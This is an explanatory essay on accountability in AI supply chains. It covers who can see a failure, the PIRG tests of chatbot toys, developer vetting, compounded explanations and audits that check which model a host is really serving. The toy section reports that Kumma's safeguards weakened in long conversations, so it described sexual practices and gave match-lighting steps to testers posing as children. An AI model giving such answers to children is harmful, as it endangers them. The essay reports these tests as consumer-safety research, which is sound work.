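# Who can see an AI failure when models pass through many hands

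## Who are the many hands between a trained model and its user?

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations whose work goes into one AI product. In the early years of machine learning, a single organisation, and often a single researcher, collected the data, trained the model and tested it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that is now common, in which one company trains a large general-purpose model, another adapts it with specialised data, and the result is a product for a particular trade. This division of labour spread faster after 2022 with large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, because businesses could rent or download one instead of paying to train their own. Hopkins and colleagues regard the division as a sign of health, since it cuts costs and lets firms specialise. It becomes a problem when a product harms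 someone and each company behind it knows only about its own part.

### From the training data to the patient

Suppose a medical clinic uses an assistant, built from ordinary parts, that books appointments by text message. One evening a patient writes that she has had chest pain since lunch and wants to see a doctor. The assistant books her in for Thursday at ten but does not tell her to call an ambulance.

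The chain behind that reply begins with the base model developer, the company that trains the general-purpose model. In the first step, pretraining, the company gathers an enormous body of text and has the model predict the next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make better predictions more likely. The developer decides which text to include.

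After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant. The developer then post-trains it on example conversations and ratings of its answers so that it follows instructions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain manner. At this stage, someone at the developer decides how the model should respond when, for example, a user mentions chest pain.

The next participant is a fine-tuner, a firm that changes the released model's weights again by training it further on its own data. The fine-tuner in our example specialises in healthcare and uses old message exchanges between receptionists and patients from two hospitals. If the receptionists always dealt with urgent cases by telephone, those cases never entered the files, and the model learns a pattern in which every message ends in a booking. A real product could easily be built this way. Hopkins and colleagues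 use the example of an app that summarises doctors' visits, with one organisation's language model, a second organisation's fine-tuning and patient data from two unrelated hospitals. That app has four participants, not counting whoever supplies the computers.

A hosting provider runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. The host chooses the hardware, the numerical precision of the stored weights, and when a new version replaces the old one. Lower precision costs less to run but can change some answers.

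The application deployer is the software company that built the assistant and sold it to the clinic. It does not change the model's weights, but steers the model with text, which is called prompting. It does this mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the patient's message and that the patient usually never sees. Here the system prompt includes the lines "Offer the earliest free slot" and "Do not give medical advice." The application deployer also sets up retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in the clinic's documents and inserts them beside the patient's message. The clinic wrote those documents, and its sheet on urgent symptoms may be four years old. The application deployer also connects tools, which are programs the model can call. Here the tool is a calendar, probably from another vendor. The model writes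 a request in a fixed format, ordinary software looks up the free slots, and the model receives the answer as text.

When the patient presses send, the model receives a single text containing the system prompt, the clinic's sheet and her message, with the calendar's reply added later. It continues that text using weights that two companies have shaped. The missing warning could come from any of these layers, or from two of them together. Perhaps the base model would have told her to call an ambulance despite the line about medical advice, and the fine-tuned model would have done so without that line. In that case, neither the fine-tuner nor the application deployer made a choice that was dangerous by itself.

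Names for these roles vary. In everyday speech, the user is the patient with the phone, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "user" for a firm, such as a bank, that runs the finished system in its business, and "recipient" for the person affected by the system's actions. EU law may class the application deployer as a "provider", a "deployer" or both.

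### How companies get hold of a model

In the most common arrangement, the provider hosts the model and customers call it over the internet. The customer's software sends and receives text through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs. The model's weights never leave the provider's machines. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) write that providers at the time did little or no checking of who their customers were or what they intended, used standard-form contracts for all but the larger clients, and charged for each call. The provider reserves the right to change or withdraw the service at any time.

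Some developers also offer fine-tuning on their own servers. The customer uploads its examples, the developer runs the extra training, and the customer then calls the altered model through the same kind of interface. Responsibility is already hard to assign at this stage, because the customer chose the data, but the developer wrote the training procedure and is the only one who holds the resulting weights.

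With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download the weights as a file. They can then run the model on their own machines, train it further, rename it and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Our fine-tuner might have started from such a download and then paid a host to run the resulting model.

Cloud companies often stand between the firm that trains a model and the one that deploys it in an application. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models alongside their own, so the deployer may have a contract with the cloud company but not with the firm that trained the model. Cobbe and colleagues draw a typical chain in which one cloud company supplies the servers beneath an AI service, sells its own AI service to another provider, and hosts the finished application. The buyer at the end may see none of this. Their examples include university exam-monitoring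 software that uses Amazon's facial recognition and a copywriting tool that repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3.

### The problem of many hands

The difficulty of blaming anyone for joint work is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually blame whoever is at the top or the institution as a whole. Thompson thought both answers distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask the same questions of each person involved.

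In a later restatement, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) sets out two criteria for responsibility. The causal criterion asks whether the outcome would have happened but for what the person did or failed to do, and the volitional criterion asks whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because everyone in the organisation could use it and nobody would be responsible. He also rejects ignorance as an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. Executives cannot plead that they did not foresee a particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By that standard, our fine-tuner is not excused simply because it didn't know that emergencies were missing from its data. We also have to ask whether a competent firm would have checked.

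Thompson also noted that when organisations go wrong, those who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known, "though usually they should have known". He proposed appointing named overseers to watch the organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes, so that next time it is clear whose task it was.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument. The people closest to a mishap often did not make the decisions that led to it, and in software this happens at several levels at once. No one in a company is responsible for every development decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules and bring in code from outside. Systems depend on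 other systems, which may be unreliable. Hardware can also be at fault, and it is not always easy to tell a hardware fault from a software one.

Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem recursive, because a system may contain a pre-trained model that is itself the work of many hands. They are still fairly hopeful, and treat tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

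Cobbe and colleagues describe chains of separate companies, each of which controls its own system and provides it to others as a service. Data flows link the services, and typically nobody has overall control. The companies involved can differ from one request to the next, since one service's output may determine where the data goes next. Most earlier writing on the subject had pictured one organisation, with its own staff, components from suppliers and somebody in charge. The cause of a failure is harder to find in a chain of companies. Inside one organisation, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, the teams responsible for different components can sort a problem out among themselves, but a clinic cannot call in the staff of a model developer with which it has no contract.

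This leads to what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon, the point beyond which a company cannot see who else is in the chain or what they do. A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those businesses deal with, but it may know nothing about the rest. Hopkins and colleagues express much the same idea mathematically, drawing the chain as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), in which every node in *V* is a model or a dataset and every edge in *E* runs from a component to something made from it. The company behind a node *v* knows the components up to *m* steps upstream and the links among them. Anything that happens between components farther up is a "hidden interaction". For example, if the fine-tuner buys a set of medical dialogues without knowing that the base model developer already trained on them, the model may be overconfident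 on that material, and the fine-tuner has no reason to check for it. Both accounts are based on reasoning about how these chains work, not on a survey of what real companies know about their suppliers.

Bommasani and colleagues warned in the 2021 Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that no channel carried complaints about finished products back to the developers of the underlying models. A patient complains to the clinic, and the clinic may complain to the software company. Unless someone passes the complaint on, the model's developer never learns of it, and other products built on the same model may keep failing in the same way.

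### American products on Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They write as advocates concerned with national security, but their account of how these models spread would hold for an open-weight model from any country. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products that do not disclose where it came from. The chairmen found that such use was already widespread and that much of it was hard to track.

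*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) gives details of the three companies the inquiry looked at closely. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those with computing and running costs of at least $5,000. It thought replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, though it could drop most of the others almost at once.

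Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely such models are used. Without an agreement, neither company has a contractual right to demand training records or an account manager to call when something breaks.

The third case is closer to our patient's position. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, sold a model called Composer 2 under its own name. It had built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, Anysphere's customers did not know what Composer 2 was built on, even though they were just one step away from the company that built it.

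Three companies are too few to show how widely products use Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. This is the one broad figure in circulation, but it doesn't show how much the models are used, because one engineer may download a model and delete it the same afternoon, while another may use a single copy to serve millions of people. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list that would let buyers see which models a product contains and where they came from.

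### Seeing a failure, seeing its cause, preventing it

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows something important that the other doesn't. In AI supply chains, it runs in both directions. Reed and colleagues write that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes, but not how customers will use them. The firms at the other end of the chain know their own use best, but may never hear of weaknesses that someone upstream has already found. Commercial secrecy prevents some of this knowledge from being shared.

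Some of this ignorance exists even when no company is withholding information. Reed and colleagues add that a company may be unaware that it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. If our assistant failed because of the fine-tuning and the system prompt together, full disclosure by every company would have helped only if someone had then tested the combination.

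The patient and the clinic can see that the assistant failed, since they have the messages and know what happened to her, but they cannot see why. Finding the cause requires access to the layers, and even then the layers are hard to separate. Hopkins and colleagues compare fine-tuned models to a blended soup, in contrast to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined. Different combinations of upstream steps could have produced the same behaviour, so a firm that has the finished model may still be unable to tell which step caused the failure.

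A company can sometimes prevent a failure without knowing its cause. The application deployer could add a few lines of ordinary software that send any message mentioning chest pain to a nurse, whether the fault lay in pretraining, in the hospital transcripts or in its own prompt. The base model developer might be the only party able to find a flaw in the pretraining data, yet have no idea that a clinic was relying on the model. After some upstream changes, no adjustment to a downstream company's own step can restore the earlier behaviour, a situation Hopkins and colleagues call "dispersed control". The company's only remedy may then be to change supplier.

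## What can each company see when something goes wrong?

If the clinic's patient complains and every company behind the booking assistant checks its records, what each company finds depends on how the model passed from one to the next. The first table covers the case where the work is most divided, in which a fine-tuner downloaded an open-weight model and trained it further, an outside host runs the result, and another company built the assistant. The outside investigator is a journalist or consumer group with no legal power to demand documents.

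| Evidence | Base model developer | Fine-tuner | Hosting provider | Application deployer | User | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's training data | Yes | Published parts | Published parts | Published parts | Published parts | Published parts |
| Weights | Base model | Base and fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | No | No | Base model |
| Developer's evaluations | Yes | Published parts | Published parts | Published parts | Published parts | Published parts |
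| Fine-tuning data | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| System prompt | No | No | While running | Yes | No | No |
| Individual conversations | No | No | While running, later if kept | If kept | Their own | Their own tests |
| Context of use | No | Intended use only | No | Yes, in general | Their own | By trying the product |
| Resulting harm | If told | If told | If told | If told | Yes | If told, or in tests |

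These entries are based on which company stores which files and whose computers the text passes through. A contract can give any company more access than its entry shows. "While running" means only that the text passes through the host's computers; the host doesn't have to read or keep it.

The developer's column is full at the top and nearly empty at the bottom, and the application deployer's is nearly the reverse. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the same split for discrimination by AI systems, and add that researchers still have little insight into how upstream choices lead to unfair results downstream. A developer can have all of its training data and still know little about what effect a particular part of it had.

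Other forms of access move the evidence around. The second table gives the cells that change.

| Who sees what | Open weights, outside host | Developer's own API | Same API, no text stored | Closed model resold by a cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: system prompt and conversations | No | While running, then for a set period | While running | Depends on the cloud company's terms |
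| Developer: fine-tuning data | No | Yes, if the customer trains there | Yes, at least during training | Depends on the cloud company's terms |
| Developer: who the application deployer is | No | Account details | Account details | Perhaps not |
| Fine-tuner: fine-tuned weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside investigator: base weights | Yes | No | No | No |

When a developer hosts its own model, it has both the training data and the live conversations passing through its machines. This arrangement puts more evidence in one place than any other, but a company that fine-tunes the model cannot see its own fine-tuned weights.

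When a company downloads a model, the developer may not see how it is used. If Airbnb alone controls the servers that run its customised Qwen models, Alibaba sees none of the guests' messages. Airbnb can then examine the weights and the conversations together, but not Alibaba's training data. Guests would complain about Airbnb, which would also hold most of the records.

When a cloud company resells a model, it has the customer's account and the traffic, while the firm that trained the model may know little more than how much it is used. A host may also change the model it serves without telling anyone, which neither table shows.

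### How long the text survives

A developer that hosts its own model can look back at a conversation only for as long as it stores the text. According to its 2025 documentation for API customers, OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law required it. OpenAI could also approve a customer for "zero data retention", which kept that customer's text out of those logs.

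A hospital or bank has good reason to want a no-storage agreement, since text that a supplier never stores cannot leak from that supplier later. Automated filters can still check a message as it passes through, but nobody at the developer can reread it afterwards. If the clinic's patient complains in the sixth week, a developer with a 30-day limit has probably deleted the exchange, and one with a no-storage agreement never stored it. The best remaining record is then the application deployer's log, if it kept one, or the messages on the patient's phone.

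Retention limits also affect investigators. If a consumer group tests a product in September and publishes in mid-November, the developer may have already deleted the conversations from its servers. The group needs its own recordings, with the date and the model setting, or it will have nothing to compare with anyone else's records.

### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. It answers children using a language model on the internet. In 2025 the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though owners could choose another in a web portal. FoloToy was therefore the application deployer, and OpenAI was the base model developer.

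The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other talking toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, November 2025). The testers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, drugs, violence and sex, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

When running on GPT-4o, Kumma told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It said knives might be in a kitchen drawer or in a block on the countertop, and advised asking an adult. When a tester raised a mature topic early in a conversation, the bear tended to give a little information and then change the subject. It was less restrained in longer sessions. In one, after a conversation about the cartoon character Peppa Pig, a tester introduced the word "kink", and Kumma described several sexual practices and asked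 which would be the most fun to explore. In other long sessions, it introduced explicit themes that the testers had not mentioned.

The testers also switched the bear, Kumma, to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, and asked how to light a match. Kumma replied that matches were for grown-ups, then gave four steps, from holding the box to blowing out the flame.

These answers do not show which model was safer. Murray and colleagues present them as samples, note that the toys often answered the same question differently, and quote the two models on different questions. A fair comparison would have required asking both models the same questions many times, with the rest of the toy unchanged. The samples do show that the problem extended beyond OpenAI's model, a detail the news coverage missed. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*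 (2025) mentions advice on finding and igniting matches in its account of why OpenAI suspended the toymaker. The detailed lighting instructions that PIRG printed came from Mistral's model, so a parent who relied on the coverage would have blamed the wrong developer for them.

Two of the other toys did better, which is some evidence that the toymaker's own work matters. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the xAI model, refused most of the dangerous questions and kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio's fine print lists OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's information, but PIRG could not establish which models the rocket used. The Miko 3 robot usually kept no memory of earlier prompts, so a conversation had little chance to drift. It still told a tester where to look for matches when the user's age was set to five. A toymaker can limit a robot's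 memory this way without knowing anything about how the model was trained.

The fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection long enough for a full test.

#### What OpenAI and FoloToy could each see

The question "Where can I find knives in the house?" is harmless from an adult who has just moved into a rented flat. OpenAI's computers received text like this through FoloToy's teddy bear, which used GPT-4o, but could not see who was holding the bear. FoloToy knew it was selling a teddy bear, but it had not trained the model and could not inspect its weights.

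OpenAI and FoloToy could each have known more than this suggests. Kumma's default opening line introduced it as the user's "best AI friend", and an attentive reader of a talking bear's system prompt would probably have recognized what the product was. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors activity for violations of its policies and gives companies tools to detect harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toymakers had to use those tools or were using them. FoloToy could have known about the weakness in long conversations, because OpenAI had said publicly in August 2025 that as an exchange grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A company putting that model into a toy had three months before PIRG's report to read the warning and test for the problem.

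PIRG exposed the failure, although it had the least access of any party in the first table. It could not see the training data, the system prompt or logs from other families. It bought the bear and talked to it for an hour, which either company could have done.

#### The suspension and what followed

Within about a week of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys but resumed sales before the end of November. The news site Futurism then found two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, among the choices in FoloToy's web portal, and concluded that the suspension appeared to be over.

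That conclusion may have been wrong. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 in March 2026, but OpenAI told PIRG that the toymaker's access remained revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* suggests that FoloToy's claim could be false, or that the company could have opened a new account under another name or be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Access through a reseller is another possibility. The public doesn't know whether FoloToy ever regained access, because the menu in a web portal shows only what the toymaker advertises, and OpenAI's statement reflects only what OpenAI believes about the accounts it has linked to FoloToy.

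When PIRG retested Kumma, the bear no longer taught children to light matches or talked about kinks, according to the December 2025 news story *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. In PIRG's next annual round, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy may have changed the model, the system prompt, a filter or all three. Outsiders can see the improvement but not which change produced it, so other toymakers cannot copy the repair.

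A company that knows about a failure may still not fix it. In 2025, PIRG found that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers. The company announced a "rigorous and detailed review". In the 2026 tests, the bunny gave explicit answers again, and its safeguards again weakened as the conversation went on.

### What five AI companies asked new customers

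A developer that cannot tell from the text that a user is a child could ask its customer what they plan to build. In March 2026 PIRG published a test of whether AI companies ask this. Its staff signed up for developer access with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. The first four asked "no substantive vetting questions", Landymore reports, and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

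PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. The test was small and covered only sign-up, which one group completed once with each company. A company might examine customers later, once their traffic grows or a filter flags something. Still, four of the five companies had no answer on file to the most useful question about a toymaker.

The missing question is odd given the companies' rules for their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar users under 13, and Anthropic bars those under 18. OpenAI's policies leave it to the companies that deploy its models to keep minors safe. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that more than two dozen toys are advertised online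 as running on leading AI models. Some of these sellers' claims may be false, which makes it even harder for a developer to find out which toys use its model.

OpenAI told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer using its API and that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help prevent harm to minors. Classifiers can detect a sexual conversation regardless of who is taking part, but they are a poor way to learn that a user asking about matches is four years old.

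A careless or dishonest toymaker can give a false answer to a sign-up question. But the question would at least identify the honest ones, whom the developer could then warn about long conversations or require to run extra tests. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore that if she were in the companies' place, she would want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. Raman and colleagues would go further and have suppliers of general-purpose models disclose whom they serve, or at least enough information for outside researchers to study the effects.

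Even the seller's own description can mislead. In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay about chatbot toys. Daily Voice reports that many of the Amazon listings they found promoted toys for children as young as three but showed age settings of 16 to 18. A developer that checked only the age setting would have concluded that the toys weren't for small children.

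### Explanations that pass through several companies

An application deployer that cannot look inside an upstream model might ask its supplier to explain the model's output, then use that explanation to build its own. Hopkins and colleagues studied how well this works. In their example, a rejected job applicant asks why a hiring tool didn't recommend them. One company's software extracts text from the CV, another's scores the candidate, and a third's uses the score to recommend whom to hire.

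The study uses a common kind of explanation, the local linear kind. Take one applicant's data, change the inputs slightly in random directions, record how the output moves, and fit the straight-line rule that best predicts those movements. Formally, for a model *g* and an input *z*, the explanation is the matrix *W* that minimises the average of

‖*g*(*z* + *δu*) − *g*(*z*) − *W*ᵀ*u*‖²

where *u* is a random direction and *δ* sets how far the inputs move. The entries of *W* show how strongly each input affects the output near that applicant. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, works along these lines.

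Each company in the supply chain can explain only its own model. It multiplies its supplier's explanation by its own, following the chain rule of calculus. Suppose an extra year of experience truly adds 2 points to the score, and each point adds 3 to the hiring tool's rating. The correct combined effect is 6. If both companies overestimate by 10 percent, they report 2.2 and 3.3, and the product, 7.26, is 21 percent too high. Some error is normal because each company estimates its explanation from a limited number of samples.

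Hopkins and colleagues prove a general limit on how fast such errors can build up. For a straight chain of *d* companies, let *e*₁ be the expected squared error in the last company's explanation and *e*_d the error in the explanation from the company farthest upstream. Then, for very small *δ*,

*e*₁ ≤ *C*ᵈ⁻¹ *e*_d + *K*(1 + *C* + … + *C*ᵈ⁻²)

The constant *C* grows with the sensitivity of the models to their inputs and with the noise in each company's estimate. *K* reflects the new error each company adds. If *C* is 2, a chain of five companies can multiply the original error by 16, not counting the new errors. The proof assumes that each company's errors average zero and are independent of everything upstream.

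The paper describes the growth as exponential and gives a case in which the error reaches the bound. But the growth is exponential only if *C* is greater than 1. With less sensitive models and precise estimates, *C* can fall below 1. The inherited error then shrinks at each step, and the total error stays within a fixed limit. The theorem therefore shows that error can grow exponentially in a long chain, but not that it always does.

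They also ran simulations, this time with branching chains in which a company could have several suppliers. Every model was a small neural network trained on artificial data with 12 input features. They ran 50 trials of 100 inputs each and estimated every explanation from 50 or 100 samples. For comparison, they computed the explanation that a single company with access to the whole system would have given.

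The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain grew longer and as each company had more suppliers. The typical squared error rose too, although it seemed to fall slightly, on a very small scale, among the most accurate tenth of cases. The third measure, which matters most to the rejected applicant, is how far they would have to move, following the explanation's advice, before the decision changed. That distance was consistently longer with the explanation assembled along the chain, so an applicant who followed it would work harder than necessary, partly on the wrong things.

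It is uncertain how far this applies to the clinic's assistant. Each simulated model produced a single number, whereas a language model produces text, and an explanation of text rarely takes the form of a table of weights. The paper also acknowledges that its training conditions were not realistic, but argues that this does not matter for comparing explanations. The safest lesson is that errors can accumulate when each company adds an estimate to one it cannot check.

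The last company could work around this problem by sending the whole chain hundreds or thousands of slightly altered inputs and fitting its own explanation to the results. Hopkins and colleagues set this option aside because they assume the company would avoid it unless absolutely necessary, as the bill for API calls could rise by several orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for a hiring tool that must explain every routine rejection. After a serious injury, however, a few thousand extra calls would be a small expense, though the method only works if the host still serves the same model.

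For routine explanations, the paper offers lawmakers two options. They could limit the length of the chain and the number of suppliers at each step, or they could require upstream companies to meet accuracy standards that become stricter as the chain grows. The second option is awkward for a base model developer, which would have to know how many companies stood between it and the person asking for the explanation.

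## How can anyone tell which model was actually running?

The application deployer behind the clinic's assistant knows which model it asked for, because its software sends the host a model name with every request, but the name alone doesn't show what actually ran. The host makes a series of choices before returning an answer. The deployer can't see most of them, and several could change what the assistant tells a patient with chest pain.

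The host may quantise the model's weights, storing each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. It may use an outdated chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the system prompt from the user's message. It may change the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, or switch off reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer. It may also put its own instructions ahead of the customer's, pass some requests to a different model, or install a newer version under the old name.

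Some changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's own service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the software from picking the most likely next words, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models on many hosts between October and December 2025 in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*. List prices stayed close to the developer's, but hosts varied widely in speed, how much text they accepted and how they handled errors. Some hosts reported a failed request as a success and returned an empty reply, which a booking program could easily mishandle. Speeds also shifted between a model's first and last weeks in the study. Several of the researchers work for a company that routes requests among hosts, so they have an interest in finding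 differences. The study did not test whether any host was running the weights it named.

### Comparing two piles of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned that last question into a standard statistical problem, and later researchers have mostly built on their test or compared their own tests with it. The auditor first needs a trusted copy of the model, which for an open-weight model means downloading the developer's file and running it. In their trials, they gave both the trusted copy and the suspect service 25 fragments of Wikipedia to continue, sending each fragment about ten times.

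Language models answer partly at random, so two honest copies will rarely produce the same text. The auditor therefore looks at how alike the answers are within each pile and between the piles. Let *k* be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. Then

*D* = average *k* within the trusted pile + average *k* within the suspect pile − 2 × average *k* between the piles

If two answers from the same pile match at 12 positions on average, but two from different piles match at only 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both piles come from the same distribution, *D* should be near zero. To learn how large *D* gets by chance, the auditor draws two piles from the trusted copy, computes *D*, and repeats this a thousand times. A suspect service fails if its *D* exceeds 95 percent of those values, so a service identical to the trusted copy would fail one time in twenty.

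With ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical compressed or watermarked version 77.4 percent of the time. A watermarked model leaves a hidden statistical mark in its text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference few customers would mind.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, each a particular model on a particular host. The audits covered four versions of Meta's Llama and nine hosting companies, and each cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed any technique that would alter answers. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every test, though the researchers say the company saw nothing before publication.

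A failed test shows that the answers differ from those of Meta's weights, but not why. Answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Yet the sample texts looked like Llama's with less variety, which a lower temperature could produce.

### Honest hosts that fail

A test this sensitive also reacts to changes that don't affect the weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took five small open models and changed only the system message, adding a single space, a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens (word fragments), or the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." The weights stayed the same, so any alarm was false. Gao and colleagues' test gave ten false alarms in fifteen comparisons, three of them caused by the single space.

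Hosts often make such additions. Wang and colleagues checked the token counts of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and found that 44 percent did not follow the model's official chat template.

Their own test identifies a model by the tools it chooses rather than by its wording. The model gets several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names, and a neutral request to schedule a meeting. The auditor records which tool the model calls. With 20 sets of tools and 50 requests per set, these preferences distinguished all 630 possible pairs of 36 open models. The added system messages caused one false alarm in fifteen comparisons. That is encouraging for a product like the clinic's assistant, which calls a calendar, but so few comparisons, all on very small models, are weak evidence.

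Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) then found in *CertClaim* that the tool test has the same weakness. They ran the genuine Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that an honest coding service might use, and tried six published methods on it. Every method wrongly flagged the honest host in at least one configuration, and three did so in every audit with reasoning turned off. When the researchers compared some of their own evidence with the default configuration alone, collecting four times as many answers raised false alarms from 23.7 to 37.0 percent, because a larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, even a harmless one.

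Loosening the threshold does not solve this, because three honest configurations moved the model's behaviour further from the default than three altered copies of the weights did, including one that had lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Lu and colleagues instead include the permitted configurations in the claim being tested. The auditor collects reference answers from each configuration and rejects the host only if no single configuration accounts for all the evidence. This kept false alarms at or below 5 percent in all 18 experimental settings.

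It also suggests that an application deployer should ask for a contract that lists the settings the host may use. Outsiders can barely check a promise that gives only a model name, but a list of settings gives them something to test.

### Audits with one-word answers

When asked for a random answer, language models tend to favour certain choices, and these differ from model to model. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all thirty times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, for under $35, and used each model's distribution of answers as its fingerprint. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed impostors were equally common, both error rates were 7.3 percent.

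Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered a model under the same name. Ten of these pairs differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of *different* models did. Updated weights or openly approved compression could explain some of these differences.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used requests such as "Name a smell" and built profiles of 94 models. To identify an unknown service, Parikh scored every candidate model *m* by adding up, over the service's answers,

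log [ (*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*) ]

*n* is the number of times that answer appears in *m*'s profile, *N* is the profile's total number of answers to that question, and *V* is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The 0.1 keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. The method picks the model with the highest score. With forty answers, it identified the exact model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for guessing. A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

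On 2 October 2026 Parikh ran an audit of OpenRouter that cost $7.20. Of the 96 endpoints that could be scored, 92 matched the model they were advertised as. Gao and colleagues found a much higher failure rate, 11 in 31, but a host can pass Parikh's test with a badly compressed copy as long as it still resembles the right model more than any of the other 93 models. When Parikh compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, which is closer to Gao and colleagues' method, 22 of the 96 stood out.

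One of the four mismatches was a plain substitution. An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers closest to those of Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of 94. When asked its name, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three tries. Three test messages were billed as 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as on hosts that serve Gemma, whereas hosts that serve Maverick bill them as 15, 40 and 21. The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

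On the day of the audit, four of ten requests for Maverick that didn't specify a host were billed at that endpoint's token counts. A customer could therefore have requested Meta's model and received Google's without making a mistake.

The other mismatches are less clear. An endpoint for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2, but so did other hosts' copies of K2.5 once Parikh switched reasoning off. When asked for one of Mistral's small models, the company's own service mostly answered like a later release. Mistral may have served the newer model under the older name, or a fixed prefix of 12 extra tokens may have changed the answers. The fourth endpoint was labeled DeepSeek V4 Flash but resembled different models on different days.

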